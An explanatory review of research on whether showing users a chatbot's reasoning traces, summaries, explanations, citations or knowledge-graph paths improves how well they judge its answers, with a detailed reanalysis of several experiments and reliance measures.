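# Does showing users the reasoning or knowledge behind a chatbot's answer change their trust and behaviour?

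## What can a chatbot show about the basis of its answer, and what might that change?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to what a person types. In their first years of public use, they mostly gave only an answer. Many now also show something about where the answer came from: the text the model generated before the answer, a shortened version of that text, a justification, links to documents, or facts from a medical database. Companies describe some of these displays as a way to check an answer. Whether they work that way is an open question. A display could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or it could just make them more likely to believe any answer. The difference matters a good deal in health, where people often cannot check the answer and may act on it soon after reading it.

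### One answer in six forms

Suppose someone who takes the antidepressant sertraline asks a chatbot whether it is safe to also take ibuprofen for a headache. The table shows one answer alone and then with five kinds of added text. All the wording is invented.

| Form | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | Check with a pharmacist first. Together the two raise the risk of stomach bleeding. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. |
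| With a reasoning trace | Before the answer, a long passage like this: "Sertraline is an SSRI, ibuprofen an NSAID. Serotonin syndrome? No, that's tramadol. Bleeding: SSRIs affect platelets, NSAIDs irritate the stomach. Wait, is one tablet fine? Age not given..." |
| With a reasoning summary | "Considered how the two medicines interact, identified bleeding as the main concern and looked for another painkiller." |
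| With a post-hoc explanation | "This is correct because sertraline makes platelets less able to form clots, while ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining." |
| With citations | Links to a health service's page on ibuprofen and to a journal article on bleeding in people who take both medicines. |
| With a knowledge-graph path | Ibuprofen → raises risk of → stomach bleeding ← raises risk of ← sertraline, with papers attached to each arrow. |

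With the bare answer, the user has only their own knowledge and whatever they look up elsewhere.

A *reasoning trace* is the step-by-step text that a model generates before its final answer. A reader can check the steps for mistakes, though in this example only a reader who knows some pharmacology would notice one. The trace's *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reflects how the model reached its answer, is also in doubt. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that people often read traces as a record of where the answer came from, despite evidence that they may not be.

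A *reasoning summary* is a shortened version of the trace, usually written by a second model. The user sees the summary but not the trace itself. The summary in the table leaves out the detour through serotonin syndrome, the question about a single tablet and the fact that the age was missing. A careful reader would have wanted to follow up on the last two.

A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification that a model gives when asked for one after it has answered. It may have no connection to how the answer arose. For their experiment, Palod and colleagues produced such explanations by having one model, DeepSeek V3, argue that answers from another model, DeepSeek R1, were correct. A user can check whether the argument is coherent and look up the facts in it.

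Citations and knowledge graphs, by contrast, point to something outside the model. Both are forms of *knowledge basis*, meaning what an answer is said to rest on. Citations often come from *retrieval-augmented generation*, a method in which the system fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. The user can open the link and check whether the document exists and supports the claim. They also have to decide whether to believe the document. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2024) note in *KNOWNET* that the web pages behind search-based chatbots vary in reliability.

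A *knowledge graph* is a database of facts stored as linked pairs, for example a drug linked to a side effect. KNOWNET, the system that Yan and colleagues built, shows how a path can end up next to an answer:

1. The language model, GPT-4, decides whether the question falls within the graph's subject. If it does not, the system works like an ordinary chatbot.
2. The model writes its answer and, as it does so, tags the things it mentions and the relations between them. A sentence about fish oil yields the triple "fish oil, contains, omega-3 fatty acids".
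3. The system turns each tagged name into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning and finds the closest entry in the graph.
4. It searches for a path of one or two links between the entries and shows the user the path with the literature behind it.

Here the chatbot answers first, and the path through the graph is then used to check the answer. This check only works for topics the graph covers. Yan and colleagues used a graph with 162,212 entries and about a million links, which they had extracted from the literature on Alzheimer's disease and non-drug treatments. It might well not cover a question about sertraline and ibuprofen. Even when the graph covers the topic, a missing path could mean either that the answer is wrong or that the graph is incomplete, and a user cannot easily tell which.

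### What the main chatbots display in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer summaries instead of reasoning traces. In Anthropic's Claude app, an expandable section labelled "Thinking" above the answer contains the summary. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a help page for users, recommends reading it as a way of "verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". Sometimes the summary breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable because Anthropic's safety systems have flagged something in the reasoning as a possible risk. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page for developers, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning and that a different model writes the summary. A user who follows the help page's advice is therefore checking the answer against a second model's account of the first model's reasoning.

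Similarly, OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its models, up to and including GPT-6.2, and returns a summary only when a developer asks for one. In OpenAI's own sample, the model is asked for the capital of France and answers Paris. The summary describes this as a well-known fact, then covers whether to add a hint of the city's charm and the decision to keep the reply brief. Almost all of it concerns tone, and apart from the assurance that the fact is well known, it gives a reader nothing to check. In the ChatGPT app, free users get fast answers by default and can select Think for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Someone who asks about sertraline without selecting Think may have little or no reasoning to open.

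Many people will use these models through another company's product, such as a pharmacy's chatbot, where the default is usually to show none of the reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* tells developers that they receive only the final output unless they turn on reasoning summaries. Anthropic's newer models likewise return an empty field unless the developer requests a summary.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is the main exception. Its *Thinking Mode* describes a service that gives developers the chain of thought itself, in a separate field from the answer. Anthropic used to do something similar. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

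The companies give two kinds of reason for withholding the trace, safety and competition. On safety, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), guidance for a pair of models that anyone can download and run, warns developers against showing the raw text to end users because it might contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, as ChatGPT does, where the summarizing model also blocks harmful content. On competition, rivals can train their own models on a model's reasoning, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent this, and adds that copied models can acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. OpenAI also listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the trace when it launched its first reasoning model,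 o1, in 2024, as the software developer Simon Willison reported in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. DeepSeek took the opposite approach, and one of its earlier guides invited users to "view, display, and distill" the text.

The form that most users see resulted from decisions about misuse and copying, not about what helps a reader judge an answer, so its popularity is not evidence that it works. Traces may also come to cover less of the process, whoever shows them. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra does more of its reasoning outside the written text.

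### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Much of the research on these displays borrows its vocabulary from older work on autopilots and industrial control systems. In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined *trust* as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. *Reliance* is what the person then does, which with a chatbot mostly means accepting or rejecting an answer. They argued that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own abilities also affect what people do. A parent who rather distrusts chatbots may still follow one's advice about medicine at three in the morning because no pharmacy is open. Another person may think highly of the same chatbot but ring the pharmacist because a mistake with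 medicines would be serious.

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer, as when the chatbot tells the sertraline user that daily ibuprofen carries no added risk and they take it. *Underreliance* means rejecting a correct answer. For instance, the chatbot might advise calling the pharmacist, but the user takes the ibuprofen without doing so. In this example, both errors lead the user to combine the two medicines, so scepticism is not automatically the safe option.

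*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right. Lee and See described it as a match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Someone who correctly believes that a chatbot gets nine in ten health questions right has well-calibrated trust in it, but still can't tell whether a particular answer is right. For that they need *discrimination*, the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Calibration can improve without better discrimination. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying the system's confidence improved the calibration of people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not separate right from wrong among answers with similar confidence scores.

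A questionnaire score cannot stand in for a decision. Researchers typically measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements about the system, often once, at the end of a session. The score reflects an impression of the whole system, whereas each decision concerns one answer. Researchers also can't treat a higher score as an improvement until they have checked whether the answers deserved it. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law school entrance test, with a chatbot to help. One group saw only the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5, and another saw the same model's answers with reasoning summaries. The people with summaries reported more trust but solved no more problems, so the questionnaire alone would have made the summaries look like a success.

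Studies use these terms inconsistently. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of wrong answers among those a participant judged correct. This measures people's judgements and is closer to overreliance than to an attitude.

### Health literacy and what it is not

People bring different skills to a display. One is *health literacy*, the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Researchers measure it with performance tests, which score people on a task, or self-report scales, on which people rate themselves. In the Newest Vital Sign, a performance test, people answer six questions, some requiring arithmetic, about the nutrition label on a tub of ice cream. In the REALM, another common performance test, they read medical words aloud. In the European Health Literacy Survey, which uses self-report, people rate how easy or difficult they find tasks such as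 understanding what a doctor tells them. In the eight-item eHEALS, also a self-report scale, they rate their ability to find and use health information online.

Self-report scales are cheap and suit online studies, but they measure how able people feel rather than how able they are. Someone who misreads medicine labels without noticing will rate the task as easy. This is a problem for research on chatbots because people who overrate their own judgement may also be the ones who glance at a tidy explanation and feel they have checked it. A study that finds no difference between high and low scorers on a self-report scale has not shown that actual skill makes no difference.

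Health literacy is easy to confuse with AI literacy, general education and knowledge of the topic at hand. *AI literacy* is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail, such as knowing that a fluent paragraph can be false or that a second model may have written the reasoning summary. People can have either kind of literacy without the other. A nurse, for example, can be expert at reading drug information and know nothing about how AI systems fail. General education tends to go along with health literacy, but plenty of graduates struggle with a dosing schedule. Knowledge of the topic is narrower than health literacy. Someone who has taken sertraline for ten years may know exactly which painkillers to avoid and still score poorly on any general test. When a study measures only one of these, a difference it attributes to health literacy may actually be due to another.

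### Two expectations

The hope is that seeing the basis of an answer helps people tell good answers from bad ones. A wrong answer might come with a visible mistake in the trace, a link to a page that contradicts it, or no path in the graph. In line with this hope, Fernandes and colleagues registered a prediction before collecting data that people who saw either a trace or a summary would solve more problems than people who saw only answers. They also predicted that summaries would give people the most accurate picture of their own performance.

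The other expectation is that showing a basis makes every answer more convincing, whether right or wrong. Palod and colleagues support this by contrasting language models with the systems studied in earlier research on explanations. Those systems were narrow and reliable but hard to understand, so the task was to help people trust them. Language models explain their answers fluently in ordinary language, but with no guarantee that the answers are correct, and they can produce a plausible justification for a wrong answer as well as a right one. Fernandes and colleagues point to evidence that even justifications containing no information can influence people's trust in a system.

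Under both expectations, people should accept more right answers. They should accept fewer wrong answers if displays help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but more if displays merely persuade them, so researchers can't distinguish between the two expectations with a study in which every answer is correct.

Whether a display helps readers check an answer or only impresses them may depend on the reader as much as on the display. Yan and colleagues designed KNOWNET for people who can already grasp complex medical concepts and interpret research findings, such as medical researchers, health science students and patient advocates. Someone without those skills would see the same arrows and list of papers, and could be just as impressed without being able to use them to check the answer. Such a reader may also gain the most from a plain link to a trustworthy page, because they had so little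 information before.

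## How can a study tell better-placed trust from more trust?

A study has to include wrong answers and count how often people accept them separately from how often they accept right ones. Much of the research on AI advice doesn't do this. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help. Their search returned 729 results, and after screening they kept 22 studies that objectively measured over- or underreliance. They excluded studies that only counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, because such counts mix good decisions with bad ones. The 22 remaining studies had no agreed set of measures.

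### The measures and what each one misses

The two basic proportions are H, the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and F, the share of its wrong answers that they accept. F measures overreliance and 1 − H measures underreliance. Most other measures combine H and F, sometimes with p, the share of the AI's answers that are right.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
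| Acceptance of right answers | H | Someone who accepts everything gets a perfect 100%. |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | F | Someone who rejects everything gets a perfect 0%. |
| Accuracy | pH + (1 − p)(1 − F) | It mixes skill with willingness to accept, and it changes with p. |
| Sensitivity, d′ | z(H) − z(F) | It doesn't show whether people accept too much or too little. |
| Response bias, c | −½[z(H) + z(F)] | It doesn't show whether people can tell right from wrong. |
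| False trust | (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F] | It ignores right answers that people reject, and it falls when the AI improves, even if people are no more careful. |
| Brier score | average of (q − y)² | It mixes calibration with discrimination, and it also depends on p. |

Sensitivity and response bias come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who watch for an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. In this theory, each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how right it seems. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The reader accepts an answer if the impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two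 averages. Response bias is the position of the threshold, and it is negative for readers who lean towards accepting answers. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose one reader accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, while another accepts 93% and 69%. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are right, the first reader's accuracy is 69% and the second's is 62%, purely because the second accepts answers more readily. If 95% of the answers are right, the first reader's accuracy is still 69%, but the second's rises to 90%.

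Studies that ask people how confident they are can use the Brier score, which is the average of (q − y)², where q is the probability a person gives that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better, and a person who says 50% every time scores 0.25. But a person can get an excellent score without being able to tell which answers are wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, someone who says 95% for every answer scores 0.0475.

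### Five displays and eight hard problems

The experiment by Palod and colleagues has the necessary design. They recruited high school graduates online because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes, and the AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, on top of three dollars for taking part.

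Each participant saw one of five displays: the answer alone, the answer with DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. A separate model wrote the two-sided explanations without being told whether the answer was right. In the paper's example, the answer is a correct solution to an integral, and the argument against it lists mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the solution itself.

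The paper reports 25 people per group, but the percentages for the answer alone and the two-sided explanation fit groups of 24. The d′ and c columns come from applying the formulas above to the acceptance rates.

| Display | H | F | Accuracy | d′ (95% interval) | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 (−0.20 to 0.52) | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.94) | −0.39 | 41.9% |
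| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 (0.03 to 0.74) | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 (0.08 to 0.80) | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 (0.18 to 0.90) | −0.19 | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. This doesn't fit the paper's abstract, which calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" on the grounds that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. If traces had merely persuaded people, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen too. The description fits the one-sided explanation better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers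 by 14.

People told right answers from wrong ones about as well with traces (d′ = 0.57) as with the two-sided explanation (d′ = 0.54), although the abstract also presents the two-sided explanation as the only display that improved this ability. Showing the summary, too, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. False trust was highest with the answer alone, even though the introduction reports that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. The authors acknowledge this result in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge could not tell right from wrong when they saw only the answer. That may well be so, but it implies that the displays gave them some information to judge by.

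The paper's argument is easier to defend if it compares the other displays with the two-sided explanation instead of with the answer alone. People accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation than with any other display. They also accepted fewer right answers with it than with a trace, which is why accuracy came out the same.

### How little 25 people per group can settle

None of this shows that traces work. The intervals for d′ in the table come from a standard formula for its variance:

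Var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₂ φ(z(F))²]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of judgements on right and wrong answers, and φ is the height of the bell curve. Miller (1996) found in *The sampling distribution of d'* that intervals based on this formula are quite accurate from about 50 to 100 judgements of each kind, as long as d′ is not very large. Each group here made 96 or 100 of each kind.

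The difference between the two groups is 0.41, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so traces may have helped a great deal or not at all. This is true even though the interval for traces excludes zero and the interval for the answer alone includes it. Similarly, the near-zero change in acceptance of wrong answers is compatible with anything from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. These figures are rough, because they treat every judgement as independent when each person made eight. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.41 would take about 80 people per group.

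The paper's statistical tests don't settle the matter either. Palod and colleagues compared each display only with the two-sided explanation, so they didn't test traces against the answer alone. Two of the tests on people's judgements reached significance. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one. Both results came from a model that allowed for differences between people and between problems. When the researchers compared raw percentages, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, but the interval ran from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. Acceptance of wrong answers differed by 11 points between the one-sided and two-sided explanations, and the interval for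 that difference also included zero when they expressed it as a standardized effect size.

Calculating d′ for each participant and averaging the results would not help. Someone who accepts all four right answers has an H of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. Researchers avoid this with small corrections, but with so few judgements, the choice of correction largely determines the result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends adding half a judgement to each count and one to each total. For a person who accepts four out of four right answers and two out of four wrong ones, this gives a d′ of 1.28. Of the alternatives that Miller examined, one gives 1.15 and another gives about 4.1.

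Participants also rated their confidence in each judgement and their trust in the AI on seven-point scales. The paper doesn't report either set of ratings, so readers can't compare Brier scores or check whether trust changed with discrimination.

### Familiarity and helpfulness

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer to the problem immediately, might be able to solve it given time, or could not solve it. Each table cell shows accuracy, then false trust.

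| Display | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

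People who said they knew the answer did best with the chatbot's answer alone or with a summary. Everyone else did worst with the answer alone, when their accuracy was slightly below 50%. The results partly support Palod and colleagues' recommendation of the two-sided explanation for people who are unsure of themselves. It had the best figures among those who thought they might solve the problem, but among those who thought they could not, traces had both the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust.

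These numbers are not a sound basis for a design. The paper doesn't give the number of judgements behind each cell, and it could be small, since 8 out of 13 would produce the reported 61.5% and 7 out of 11 the 63.6%. The first column also reflects a different procedure, because only people who said they knew the answer had to write down their own before seeing the AI's.

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of traces. Participants found traces helpful least often, even though traces were the only explanations that the answering model itself produced while working out its answer.

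People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. The paper's percentages imply that about 55% of the answers were right in the first case and about 44% in the second, so acceptance differed by 51 points but correctness by only 11. It isn't clear whether finding the trace helpful led people to accept the answer, because they were asked about helpfulness after they had judged the answer. Someone who has just decided that an answer is right may be more inclined to call its explanation helpful.

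### Judging an answer and changing one's mind

Most participants in this experiment never gave an answer of their own, so an accepted answer could mean that the display persuaded them or that they already leaned that way. Other researchers ask people to answer first, then show the AI's answer and let them revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures for this design, both restricted to cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed:

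- Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to a right AI answer / times the person was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own right answer / times the person was right and the AI was wrong.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets that used this design, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. An H of 34% and an F of 20% give a d′ of about 0.43, almost the same as for the one-sided explanation in the exam experiment. But c is about +0.6, a strong lean towards rejecting, whereas the exam participants leaned towards accepting. People who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to change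 it. Berger and colleagues also found no clear overall rise in d′ across 16 conditions in which the AI explained itself, mostly by highlighting words or showing examples.

Poor reliance can come from poor calibration or from poor discrimination, and the usual measures mix the two, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out. Guo and colleagues separate them by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the human's answer and the AI's:

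- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

R is the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff, and Rᵐ is the payoff if that decision-maker must follow the AI as often as the participants did. B is the participants' actual payoff. Δ is R minus the payoff from always following either the human or the AI, whichever is better overall. If most of the loss comes from reliance, telling people how accurate the AI is might fix it. If most comes from discrimination, people need better information about each case or more reason to use the information they have.

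People may judge an AI correctly without acting on that judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, then saw an AI's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They agreed with the planted errors much less than with the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) as after a correct one (17%). Measuring only their agreement with the AI would not have revealed this.

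### How often the AI is right

Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because with a nearly perfect AI every display would seem to work. This makes the experiment efficient, but its false trust figures apply only to an AI that is wrong half the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people shown a trace still accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, false trust would be (0.05 × 0.54) / (0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.54), or 3.7%.

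| Display | False trust, p = 50% | False trust, p = 95% | Accuracy, p = 50% | Accuracy, p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47.3% | 4.5% | 53.1% | 59.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 3.7% | 60.5% | 73.6% |
| Reasoning summary | 43.6% | 3.9% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 4.0% | 58.0% | 72.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 40.9% | 3.5% | 60.4% | 67.0% |
| Accepting everything | 50.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |

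The two-sided explanation falls from virtually tied for first among the displays to third. Once the AI is right more than about 64% of the time, people are more accurate with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one, even though they are slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers from the 95% accurate AI, people with the one-sided explanation would accept 129 more right answers than people with the answer alone, and only 2 more wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would still be far more accurate than people using any of the displays in the table.

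This happens with real participants too. In a lie-detection task, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people advised by a model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%. They would have done better by following it every time. Berger and colleagues found much the same for fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Taking more of the AI's advice would have made people more accurate, even if they got no better at telling when it was right.

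Accuracy, however, counts every mistake equally. If a chatbot wrongly says that two medicines are safe together, accepting its answer could put someone in hospital, whereas rejecting a correct answer may only lead to a call to the pharmacist. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore defines overreliance as having a threshold for accepting answers that is too low for the stakes. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, a person should accept an answer only when the chance that it is right exceeds k / (k + 1). At 95% AI accuracy, the two-sided explanation becomes preferable to the one-sided one when k is above about 11. The answer alone becomes preferable to the one-sided explanation only when k is above about 67. Some health questions may well have a k above 11, and a few a k above 67.

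All of these projections assume that H and F stay the same when the AI improves, and they probably don't. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. When one item in ten was a target, individuals missed about half of the targets. Wrong answers from a good chatbot are also rare, so people may well accept a larger share of them than they did in the exam experiment. Suppose people with traces keep their d′ of 0.57 but become lenient enough to accept 80% of wrong answers. They would then accept about 92% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers from the 95% accurate AI, they would accept 40 wrong ones instead of 27, while their overall accuracy would rise from 74% to 89%.

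The effect of a display can also change with the AI's accuracy. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that offered analysis instead of a recommendation reduced both over- and underreliance when its performance was low, but not when it was high. Testing a display directly at 95% accuracy takes many participants. Someone who judges 20 answers would see only one wrong answer, so collecting 100 judgements of wrong answers would take 100 people per display, compared with 25 in the exam experiment.

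## Does seeing step-by-step reasoning change trust and decisions?

Palod and colleagues tested about 25 people per display, too few to establish whether reasoning traces help. Two larger experiments had 752 and 559 participants, and both teams preregistered their predictions and methods before collecting data. In both, people who saw reasoning trusted the AI more, but the teams also reported drawbacks. In one experiment, people making hiring decisions benefited less from their own knowledge, and in the other, people solving logic problems misjudged how well they had done.

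### Hiring decisions and knowledge the AI lacks

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked participants to act as hiring managers. They paid each person four dollars for taking part and up to six dollars more depending on performance. A decision went like this:

1. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a list of past candidates with their education and experience, each scored from 1 to 5, and whether they had been hired.
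2. It then received a new candidate's two scores and recommended hiring or not hiring.
3. For some decisions, the participant had relevant information that the AI lacked, and the researchers told them so.
4. A third of the participants saw only the recommendation, a third saw it after a brief piece of reasoning, and a third saw it after a more extensive one. The reasoning appeared word by word, as it does in commercial chatbots.
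5. The participant decided whether to hire the candidate. The decision buttons stayed locked for five seconds to discourage people from rushing.

People who saw no reasoning watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" for as long as the brief reasoning would have taken to appear. Without this equal wait, the brief reasoning might have seemed persuasive only because people had to wait for it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI when people had extra information | Accuracy gained from the extra information |
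|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that showing reasoning makes people use their own knowledge less. Chatbot users often know relevant facts that the chatbot doesn't. For example, someone taking sertraline may not think to mention a past stomach ulcer, although it makes ibuprofen much riskier for them.

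The shifts are small. With reasoning, people went along with the AI in about four more decisions out of 100, and the extra information kept more than four-fifths of its value even in the extensive group. Calling reasoning a "powerful persuasive heuristic", as the abstract does, seems too strong for an effect this small. The gain from the information could also have shrunk without people making more mistakes, because it is the difference between their accuracy with and without the information, and reasoning may have improved the decisions they made without it. But people also agreed with the AI more often when they had the information, which fits crowding out better.

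For this experiment, Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite Gemini's raw reasoning trace because it was too long to read in the time available. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the decision, written in the first person as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they asked for only the first sufficient reason and ruled out anything like "difficult to decide". Both versions therefore looked like traces but argued for one side, much like a post-hoc explanation.

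The paper's own example shows how this reasoning can hide contrary evidence. The candidate has an education score of 1 and an experience score of 3, and the AI recommends against hiring. The brief reasoning cites someone with an education score of 4 and the same experience who was turned down. But the model's list also includes someone with an education score of 4 and *less* experience who was hired, which weakens the precedent. The extensive version mentions this person only as another profile the new candidate doesn't fit.

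A raw trace might have had a different effect, because it could include remarks that remind people of something they know that the AI hasn't been told. The invented sertraline trace at the start, for example, includes a note that the user's age is missing. The rewriting instructions left little room for such remarks. Participants also couldn't tell the AI what they knew and ask again, as chatbot users can. The result probably applies best to short, confident summaries that people read without replying.

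### Ten law-school problems with a chatbot

Participants in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues had a real conversation with the chatbot. For each of the ten logic problems, they had to send it at least one message, wait for its reply, choose their own answer and rate their confidence in that answer. They could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw answers with summaries, and a third saw a full reasoning trace before each answer. The researchers had selected the problems so that the AI solved five of the ten, and someone who always copied its answer could therefore expect to score about 5.

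| Measure | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Confidence in own answers, from 0 to 100 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Brier score for own answers | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Average time for the whole study | 43 min | 51 min | 59 min |

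Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and left scores almost unchanged. The 95% interval for the difference in scores, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations, runs from about −0.4 to +0.2 problems, so the summaries are unlikely to have helped people solve even half a problem more out of ten. The group that saw summaries took 16 minutes longer than the answer-only group, partly because they had to give three extra ratings per problem.

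People who saw full traces trusted the AI about as much as people who saw summaries, but they solved 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer. All three groups scored significantly above the AI's own score of 5, although the paper's discussion places the full-trace group at the AI's level. No group worked without the chatbot, so the scores don't measure how much the chatbot itself helped.

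### Why the full traces may not be to blame

The drop of 0.7 problems is too large to put down to chance, but the full-trace group's answers also came from a different model. OpenAI hides GPT-5's raw reasoning, so the researchers used OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b for this group. Both models scored 5 out of 10 on the chosen problems, but they could have failed on different ones. GPT-5's mistakes may have been easier to spot, or it may have handled follow-up questions better. Either would have given the other two groups an advantage unrelated to the traces.

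The full-trace group also had to press a button to reveal the answer once the trace had finished, whereas the summary group saw the summary and the answer in one message. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped, because it gave people a chance to form their own view first, so traces may do more harm than they measured. But the button could also have hurt, for instance if people settled on an answer halfway through a trace they didn't fully understand and never reconsidered it. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Fernandes and colleagues describe the comparison between summaries and answers alone as the cleanest, since GPT-5 produced both.

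The finding on overestimation has the same weakness. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, so the full-trace group overestimated itself more only because it solved fewer. People's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores (correlation about 0.1 in every group), so anything that lowers scores, including a less helpful model, would widen the gap in the same way. Neither the estimates nor the confidence ratings for individual answers differed significantly between the groups, although the paper states that traces inflate people's confidence in their own performance.

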